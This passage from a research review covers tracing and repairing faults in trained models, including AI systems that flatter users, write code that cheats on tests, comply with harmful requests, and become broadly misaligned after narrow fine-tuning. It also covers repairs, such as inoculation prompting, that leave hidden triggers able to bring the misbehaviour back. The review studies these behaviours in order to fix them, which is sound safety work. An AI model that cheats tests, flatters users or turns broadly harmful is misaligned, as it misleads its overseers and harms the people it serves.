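| Both answer a harmless question, accepted response is longer | $(0,2)$ | 0.32 |

The last pair is unrelated to the fault but still gets a positive score because it rewards length. The further down the ranking a developer goes, the more such pairs a repair is likely to include.

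In the real data, one of the five highest-ranked pairs (similarity 0.58) began with a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Such labels could easily have come from how the dataset was built. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded one became the accepted response. If the grader gave credit for obeying detailed instructions, it would sometimes have preferred a harmful answer to a refusal.

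The researchers also checked the vector by adding it to the earlier version's activations. This made that version comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. They then changed the 378,000 training pairs, repeated the preference training, and tested each new model on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects reported |
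|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Mathematics and instruction following about the same, slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics, slightly more over-refusal |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. According to the main text, removing pairs did not worsen over-refusal, but the appendix shows a slight increase. Some increase is unsurprising, because the lowest-ranked pairs, which stayed in the data, include some that teach the model to refuse fairly innocent requests. In one, the accepted response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

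The 84% result has two weaknesses. Four ways of ranking the data produced four different sets of source models, and the best set came from a variant that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. The repair is also much less targeted than removing 30,000 pairs, though it is easy to describe. If the 20 models had supplied responses equally often, four of them would be involved in about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000, most of which would have had nothing to do with the fault.

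Goodfire compared the vector with two other ways of ranking pairs: a gradient-based estimate of influence and a language model that judged how toxic each response was. The vector did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when they removed the smallest number they tried. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These prices leave out the search for suitable prompts, which the toxicity judge does not require. The researchers started that search with 8,000 prompts and collected 100 responses to each from both versions, with and without a formatting instruction, which left 3.2 million responses for a language model to score.

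*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that simple rankings of this kind approximate a more computationally demanding influence function that measures the effect on a concept instead of on one particular output.

The researchers also searched for faults without choosing a target in advance. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs and clustered the similarities, which revealed the growing compliance with harmful requests. In one of these clusters, however, the accepted responses refused and the rejected ones complied. A developer who read only those pairs would have expected preference training to make the model safer.

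### Choosing pairs by a readable feature

A developer can use a similarity score to find which pairs to change, but not to learn what those pairs have in common. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to describe what the pairs share. They convert the two responses in each pair into numerical summaries and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference down into a few of 32 features. A language model describes each feature, and a regression estimates how it affects people's choices, with response length held constant.

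In data from LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses, refusal was the feature with the largest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often chose toxic content instead. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, annotators preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

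To repair the fault, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the data. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

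A developer can explain this repair in one sentence. Where users had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, the refusal now counts as the preferred answer. This description is approximate, however. The features capture about two thirds of what a conventional reward model can predict about people's choices, and Movva and colleagues advise developers to read the examples before relying on a feature's label. They did not train a chatbot with the repaired reward model, so the repair's effect on actual conversations is unknown.

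### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The fault became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, provided a clue to its source. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions.

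The company then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs that mentioned the creatures. This explained the habit in Nerdy conversations but not elsewhere. When OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The company attributes this to a feedback loop in which playful outputs earned high rewards, some of them contained goblins, and such outputs became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

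Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

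Several independent comparisons point to the same reward as the cause, which is good evidence. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. The drop in GPT-5.4 shows that withdrawing the personality removed many mentions of goblins from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped tending to produce them. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained from the start with the corrected reward and filtered data.

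### Faults without a few culprits

Removing data works best if a fault depends on a limited set of examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a fault that does not depend on such a set. They fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The models then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. About 45% of one model's answers to the test questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference, while removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

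So the ranking was informative, but acting on it repaired little because the examples can substitute for one another. Training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. Paulo and colleagues also found that models differ in which examples matter most, so a ranking computed with one model works less well for another.

Those examples were all visibly bad advice, whereas *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examines habits that an OLMo model picks up during assistant training, such as telling people that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training texts contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing 10% of the texts did not make the model say it less, whichever attribution method was used to choose them. For most habits, no method beat removing texts at random. Many of the habits also appeared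 when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that earlier training had already instilled these habits and that almost any assistant training brings them out.

The same methods worked on a fault that the researchers planted by mixing risky financial advice into ordinary conversations. Refusal was the main natural behaviour that filtering could change. This agrees with the results from Goodfire and from Movva and colleagues, whose repairs both concerned refusal, but it also means those results may not carry over to other faults. The negative results are limited too, because the researchers saved money by training only a small add-on to the model, using 1% of the usual data.

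Even where the responsible examples exist, most people who use a model can't look for them. Goodfire's research on preference data includes *Predictive data debugging*, which tries to forecast faults before training. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, notes that this research required the data, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes. A hospital that buys a finished model usually has none of these. Access may not be enough for faults that come from a model's original training text, since even Grosse and colleagues, working with Anthropic, could search only a fraction of it.

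Retraining is the other main expense. Xiao and Aranguri had to repeat only the preference training, because they had the version of the model saved just before it. Fixing a fault from an earlier stage would require repeating everything that came after. Retraining also delays the repair, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.5. Until it is finished, the developer can list every example the repair removes but can only estimate what the new model will do.

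## Can side effects be predicted before the repair is made?

An experiment from 2025 suggests that developers who retrain a model on programming examples should also test it on unrelated subjects, which they probably wouldn't otherwise do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things other than programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Paulo and colleagues later studied it with bad career advice.

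When the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it.

Repairs rarely involve deliberately bad examples, but harmless ones can also make a model broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, saw this happen when they fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes did not have this effect. A developer therefore can't rule out side effects by checking that every training example is harmless.

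Some forecasts are about whether training will change a behaviour the developer already has in mind, such as refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have tested these most often, with mixed results. Other forecasts might reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, and researchers have made a few striking discoveries of this kind. The developer also needs to know what a planned repair will break, but there is very little evidence on forecasting this.

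### Why narrow training has broad effects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model on which Betley and colleagues had found the effect. They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of the model on wrong answers. Every copy became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

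The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active, and steered the model with the candidates to see which changed its behaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. In their explanation, a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including the rest of those characters' behaviour.

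Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four open models that likewise produce or suppress the misalignment. They traced these features to web documents about topics such as villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

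*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that changing only the format of the training data, for instance by turning a conversational answer into a computer function that returns the same words, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The paper rejects the idea that the model simply switches to an evil persona. In one model, the directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and on financial advice (an average cosine of 0.77), but unrelated after training on medical advice and on insecure code (-0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, so a developer who reuses a direction from one faulty model can make another worse.

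Nadaf's results support parts of both accounts. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and found that the directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped strongly. Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and all the measurements come from one model. Much of the tendency probably exists before fine-tuning, but a developer can't tell from that alone which data will bring it out.

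Even an apparent recovery needs checking. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 35 short steps of training on secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in other models, but attributes most of it to a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could again train the models into misalignment and back.

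### Forecasting a behaviour that someone has named

The most direct forecast would imitate the effect of training without doing it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the training examples through the untrained model and average the activations into a vector $h$. They then ask the model a question and add this vector to its activations $a$ at every layer:

$$\tilde a=a+\alpha h$$

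The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now names the panda as its favourite animal more often, the forecast is that training on the data will make it favour pandas.

They tested this with data designed to give models a hidden preference. People and language models had screened the examples, which appeared unrelated to the preferred subject. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o flagged nothing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each subject.

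| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right for three subjects and the size roughly right for two, but it got the direction wrong for New York. Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, and a developer who hasn't trained the model can't know which value that is. The method takes only about a fifth of the computing time that training does, so it may be worth running as an early warning, although it can find a preference for pandas only if someone thinks to ask about animals.

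Li and colleagues forecast something narrower, namely which questions a misaligned model will answer badly. They take the activations $h_x$ for a question $x$ in the original model and measure their distance from the average $\bar h$ for the training data:

$$d(x)=1-\cos(h_x,\bar h)$$

One study used 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, where -1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In the original models, it was close to zero. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

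The correlation of -0.73 is for groups of up to 20 questions, and averaging over a group removes much of the noise that would affect a forecast for a single question. Li and colleagues also report the layer that gave the best correlation, although many other layers worked too. More importantly, developers can't use the distance to tell whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all, since harmless data also lie close to some questions and far from others. If they already have a reason to worry, they can use it to decide which questions to check.

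A third approach starts from the first step of training. Nadaf calculated how that step would change the probability of misaligned answers to each question, and compared this with the actual changes over the next 375 steps. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80, but most of it reflected how easily the answers to each question shift under any training. The calculated shift towards misalignment was slightly larger for insecure code than for the security-course version. But when the fine-tuned models answered freely, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version.

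If side effects can't be predicted, a trial run can still give an early warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Their tests detected misalignment only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad.

### Reading preference data before training

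In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to forecast changes that nobody has named. They studied Dolci, the open collection of preference pairs behind the OLMo 3 models. Their company, Goodfire, puts its size at about 260,000 pairs. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of forecasting through a platform called Silico, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

The method looks for concepts that are more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, or the reverse:

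1. Run both responses of every pair through a sparse autoencoder and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, so that one group might represent refusal and another religious language.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response people preferred.
4. For each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.
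5. Subtract the same measure for all other pairs, and keep only results that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

For each pair, every feature of a concept counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, -1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for the concept is the average over the concept's features. The forecast for a concept in one group of pairs is then

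$$\Delta=\bar u_{\text{group}}-\bar u_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\bar u_{\text{group}}$ is the average score of the pairs in the group and $\bar u_{\text{rest}}$ that of all other pairs.

In an invented example, one group of preference pairs contains requests for dangerous information disguised as fiction. Only the preferred response refuses in 10% of these pairs, and only the rejected response refuses in 50%, so the average for refusal is -0.4. If the average for all other pairs is +0.1, the difference, $\Delta$, is -0.5. The forecast is that preference training will make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

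The subtraction matters because preferred responses are often longer, which makes many features look preferred. The grouping in step 3 ignores the preferences because using them would make the result circular.

Each forecast belongs to a group of pairs, so a developer can read the examples responsible, along with a language model's description of the group. This is an advantage over tracing a fault after training, which can't begin until someone notices the fault. Bhalla and colleagues also built a version that groups the pairs by their prompts, which helps find habits that appear only in response to certain requests.

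To check the forecasts, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, sampled its answers to Dolci prompts before and after preference training, and measured how much each concept had increased or decreased. The forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning that a straight line through them accounts for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across concepts. The version based on prompts had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have a clear effect.

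An $R^2$ of 0.9 is high, but it describes only average changes on the kinds of prompts in the training data. It does not mean that a developer can foresee 90% of the model's new behaviors. The same autoencoder also produced the forecasts and measured the outcomes, so a change that its features don't capture would not count as an error.

The researchers found better evidence for discovery by reading the groups. In one, the preferred responses were detailed fan fiction about characters who pass gas beside a pond and kill the fish, while the rejected responses politely declined to write it. In others, the preferred responses flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, or offered more links on sensitive topics. After training, the model did all of these things more often. Ai2 (2026), which publishes Dolci, contrasts the fan fiction with harmful requests, which researchers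 already knew to test. But Bhalla and colleagues chose to present the most interesting cases, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed.

### Reward as a sum of concept scores

Finding a bad lesson in the data does not yet prevent the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. If the reward combines scores for separate concepts, the best possible model satisfies

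$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac1\beta\sum_i\log c_i(x,y)+K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is the probability after ideal training. The score $c_i$ measures how strongly the response expresses concept $i$. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point, and $K(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A repair should cancel the term for the unwanted concept and leave the other terms unchanged.

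Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a question with or without links, and both answers are equally useful. The data happen to favour links, with a score of 0.9 for the answer that has them and 0.3 for the other. If $\beta$ is 1, training makes the answer with links three times as probable as the other, so its share rises from 50% to 75%. The four interventions try to keep it at 50%:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or single words within them, whose preference the links explain. The remaining data no longer favour links.
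- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "include links" during training and drops it afterwards. The instruction already makes links more common, so the weights have less to learn.
- Activation steering works in the same way, but adds a direction for links to the activations instead of adding words to the prompt.
- Reward shaping subtracts the concept from the reward directly, $r'=r-\lambda s$, where $s$ is a score for links read from the activations and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

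All this assumes that the concepts are independent. If answers with links also tend to have better sources, subtracting the score for links may make the sources worse.

### Goblins and weakened refusals

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the interventions on faults they had planted. For one fault, a reference to OpenAI's goblins, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in an earlier stage of training to mention goblins, and added preference pairs in which the preferred response mentioned them. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. All four interventions greatly reduced these mentions. Filtering single words was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on any particular word.

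The goblin test shows that the interventions can work when the researchers know the trait and have built a clean direction for it from separate examples. The weakened refusals are a more realistic case because nobody planted them. Some preferred responses in Dolci complied with dangerous requests framed as fiction, and the forecasts pointed to these examples. After preference training, the models did comply with harmful requests more often, but they also refused fewer harmless ones.

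The researchers tried to restore the refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Reward shaping worked most consistently. It raised refusals of harmful requests, mostly without adding refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the general improvement from preference training. Filtering can only keep the model from learning a bad behavior, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can make it refuse more than it did before.

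Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this test. Activation steering failed at first. The researchers steered the model towards refusal while training it on preferred responses, some of which taught it to comply. The trained model then reacted less to the refusal direction, perhaps because training had compensated for the steering. Steering during training on the rejected responses worked better, because it accounted for the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

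### Links and physics

The interventions were much less effective against the rare habits that the forecasts had uncovered. For four of these habits, Bhalla and colleagues compared the model before preference training, after ordinary preference training, and with their best intervention. The intervention reduced each habit on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and invented links were still more common than before preference training.

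The researchers explain the failures differently. For the fan fiction, they removed the matching preference pairs, but an earlier stage of training had included a much larger group of similar texts, so other preference pairs could strengthen the habit indirectly. For the flattery about physics, there was hardly any signal to subtract because the data contained little flattery outside the physics group. When the researchers increased $\lambda$ to reduce flattery in general, it fell only to roughly its level before preference training, and general accuracy began to drop.

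A developer can therefore have an accurate forecast and still have no repair. For example, "flattery in answer to physics questions" combines concepts, and the sum has no separate term for that combination. Goodfire suggests rewriting the examples responsible for the behavior instead, but has not yet shown that this works.

### What the repair itself changes

Side effects on formatting are easy to measure because a program can count each kind of formatting. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce bold text, emojis, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes one at a time. Most interventions also reduced the kinds they had not targeted. The team expected some spillover, since these habits tend to occur together, but did not forecast how much. Interventions based on sparse autoencoder features spilled over less, but they also reduced the target less. Each feature may be so narrow that it takes several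 to represent bold text.

In Tan and colleagues' simplest test of inoculation prompting, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but answered ordinary questions in English. In three cases of emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. This would also explain the effect of presenting insecure code as course material.

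But the trait may remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions still brought out broad misalignment. One was "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training and which does not ask for broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with inoculation, with diluting bad data and with later training on good conversations. The repaired models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, and the triggers are difficult to list beforehand. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a prompt that negates the original instruction can be a trigger, so a developer who later tells the model not to be evil might bring back the behaviour the repair had suppressed.

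Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method by Casademunt and colleagues, takes the opposite approach by removing the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations throughout training, so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. In Nadaf's experiment, the same idea also kept the model from learning the narrow task. Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine tests where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one test, the answers were in French and gave reckless advice about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than the best alternatives, including inoculation prompting, but it did slightly better than inoculation prompting on traits that a prompt could not bring out.

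Riché and colleagues' own method performed best on average. It trains a small removable add-on to show the unwanted trait, keeps the add-on in place while the model learns the task, and then discards it. This left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompts did. But the averages are very uncertain, and the ranking of the methods changed a good deal from one test to another, so a developer can't assume the method with the best average will suit a particular fault.

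### Forecasting what a repair will fix and break

With inoculation, the developer can at least estimate before training whether a prompt will work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reasoned that a prompt can account for a trait only if it brings out that trait in the model before training. They measured how strongly each candidate prompt did this, then trained a model with each prompt and measured how well the prompt kept the model from learning the trait.

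| Unwanted trait in the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies in online debates | 0.69 |
| Code that cheats on tests (Mixtral) | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | 0.57 |
| Code that cheats on tests (Qwen 2, base model) | forecast failed |

Many repairs have to deal with a spurious feature like the one in the restaurant reviews, where the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to that feature. In the Qwen 2 test, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, so the forecast could not rank them, but training with them still reduced cheating. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against agreeing with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The check is useful for discarding weak prompts, but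 it forecasts only the repair's success, not what else the prompt will change.

In 2023, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tried to predict which individual outputs a repair would fix and which it would break (*An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*). They studied Arachne, a method that finds the weights most responsible for an error and searches for better values. They used it to repair the three most frequent confusions in each of three image classifiers, which covered clothing, everyday objects and traffic signs. This gave them nine repaired models and a record of every output the repairs had fixed or broken.

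From this record they trained simple predictors. For each picture, a predictor receives four numbers that describe the original model's output:

- how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers
- the gap between its two most probable answers
- the probability it gives to the right answer
- its loss on the picture

The predictors recognised broken outputs with an AUC of 0.93 and fixed outputs with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repairs tended to break low-confidence correct answers and often failed to fix high-confidence wrong ones. This is consistent with a small change in the weights, which would flip low-confidence answers more easily.

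These are real forecasts of a repair's side effects, but a developer would find them less useful than the AUC suggests. Ishimoto and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the outputs were broken, but few outputs break in practice. If a repair broke 100 of 10,000 correct outputs, a predictor with the rates they report would flag about 91 of the 100, along with about 1,600 that the repair leaves intact. The developer could still use these flags to narrow down which outputs to check by hand.

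The researchers also trained and tested the predictors on the same nine repairs, so the results don't show how well the predictors would forecast the side effects of a new one. The predictors require the right answer for each input and cover only one repair method for small image classifiers. For language models, a developer can calculate how an edit spreads within a layer, but Bhalla and colleagues checked forecasts for ordinary preference training and did not test whether the same method could forecast the side effects of their four interventions.

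## When can the effects of a repair be guaranteed?

A forecast of side effects can be wrong, and a developer repairing a model for a hospital or an aircraft may need certainty. The developer can use a readable model and calculate what each edit will do, as with the asthma term, or keep an unreadable network and compute the repair in a way that guarantees the result with a mathematical proof.

### Editing a model that people can read

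*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit generalised additive models (GAMs) by hand. In the paper's example, doctors believe that the risk of dying from pneumonia should rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they select that part of the model's age curve and replace it with a smooth rise. One panel shows the model's updated accuracy as they edit, and another describes the patients whose predictions change. A third records each edit and the reason for it, so that anyone can compare or undo edits.

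Suppose the age term is 0.2 at 81 and 0.8 at 87, but jumps to 0.9 at 85 (invented figures). Replacing the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87 lowers the term at 85 to 0.6. An 85-year-old patient's score of -1.0 then falls to -1.3, and the predicted risk falls from 26.9% to 21.4%. Scores for patients aged 80 or 88 don't change. The developer can make this calculation for every possible patient.

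Only the arithmetic is certain. If the model also has a term that combines age and cancer, the jump may remain in that term for cancer patients. The accuracy panel can also mislead, because correcting the asthma term would probably lower the accuracy it shows. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes two editing examples and a user study of the tool, but such a study can't establish whether the users' medical beliefs are right.

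### Putting readable concepts inside a network

An additive model needs attributes that mean something on their own, and the pixels of an X-ray don't. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) therefore splits the prediction into two steps:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

A network $g$ first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs present", and $f$ predicts the answer from the concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept, and $f$ then recomputes the answer. Such corrections substantially improved accuracy, and even without them the models did about as well as ordinary networks.

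This kind of correction repairs one prediction but leaves the fault in $g$, so the model may miss the next bone spur too. A developer can change the model itself by editing $f$. If $f$ is a weighted sum, the effects of this edit are as predictable as those of editing the additive model, provided each concept encodes only what its name suggests.

Concepts may contain more information than their names suggest, because they are usually numbers, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose $g$ gives "bone spurs" a value of 0.90 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.99 for X-rays from another. Both values look like "present", but $f$ can learn to tell the hospitals apart and use a spurious feature that isn't in the list of concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied explanation tools to such models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

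Hidden information also makes corrections less predictable. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), people in practice "correct" a concept by setting its value to the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual range, so the effect depends on how the model uses that range. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models whose evidence was concentrated in the right concepts responded more strongly to corrections, both right and wrong. This fits the idea that other models bypass their concepts, though the paper says it did not measure information leakage directly.

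Strict yes-or-no concepts leave less room for extra information, but correlated concepts remain a problem. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that when concepts are correlated, one mistake may require several corrections. For example, a doctor who adds the missing bone spur may also have to correct every other sign of joint damage that the network missed along with it.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) proposes a lighter change that works on any network with a linear last layer. It refits only that layer, so that each answer depends on just a few features. If a developer then sets the weight $w_i$ of feature $h_i$ to zero, the score changes by exactly $-w_ih_i$. The developer still has to interpret what $h_i$ detects, as with the neuron that responded to a patient of 72. The developer knows the edit's effect on every input the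 network has processed, but can't say in words which future inputs it will affect.

### Why some networks allow a proof

Proofs about ordinary networks start from the fixed function $\sigma$ in each layer. The most common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Within a region, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so its output is a linear function of its input. The network's graph therefore consists of flat pieces, one for each region.

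An invented network has one unit, $f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and takes inputs from 0 to 4. The unit is off for inputs up to 1 and on for inputs above 1. Suppose a safety rule requires outputs between 0 and 2. The network breaks the rule for every input above 3, and its output reaches 3 at $x=4$.

The obvious repair is to lower the weight on $x$ from 1 to some smaller $w$. This makes the line less steep, but it also moves the point where the unit switches on from 1 to $1/w$. The effect is easy to follow with one unit, but in a large network, one changed weight can switch many units in later layers on or off, and finding a repair that is certain to work becomes infeasible even for a single layer.

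Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its weights and determines which units are on. The second copy takes over those decisions and computes the values. Only the second copy gets new weights, so the regions stay where they were. In the example, the repaired network outputs 0 up to $x=1$, and above that

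$$f'(x)=(1+\Delta_1)\,x-1+\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes to the weights. This is a straight line between 1 and 4, so it stays within the limits if both of its ends do. A rule about infinitely many inputs has become four inequalities:

$$0\le\Delta_1+\Delta_2\le2,\qquad 0\le3+4\Delta_1+\Delta_2\le2$$

Finding the smallest $|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|$ that satisfies them is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. The answer is $\Delta_1=-\frac13$ and $\Delta_2=\frac13$, which gives $f'(x)=\frac23(x-1)$.

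| Input (invented example) | Original output | Repair with both limits | Repair with the upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | -0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The output at $x=2$ changes even though it was already allowed, because the rule permits both the old and new values. In the last column, the developer has forgotten to state the lower limit, so the smallest change is $\Delta_1=-0.25$ alone. This change provably meets the rule as written, but the output now drops abruptly to -0.25 just above $x=1$.

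For a list of separate inputs, the method also works with activation functions other than ReLU. If the linear programme has no solution, no such repair of the chosen layer exists. Failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that a repair is impossible, because the developer may have chosen poor settings. Rank-one edits also come from a formula, but the formula doesn't guarantee the model's answer.

### Confining the repair to one region

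The smallest change to the weights is not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that a single changed weight can affect inputs far from the failure. They also object to the abrupt jumps that the two-copy design can create at the edges of regions. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network alone and adds a small second network to its output:

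1. Find the linear region that contains the failure.
2. Use a linear programme to find a linear correction $p(x)$ that satisfies the rule everywhere in the region and whose largest value is as small as possible.
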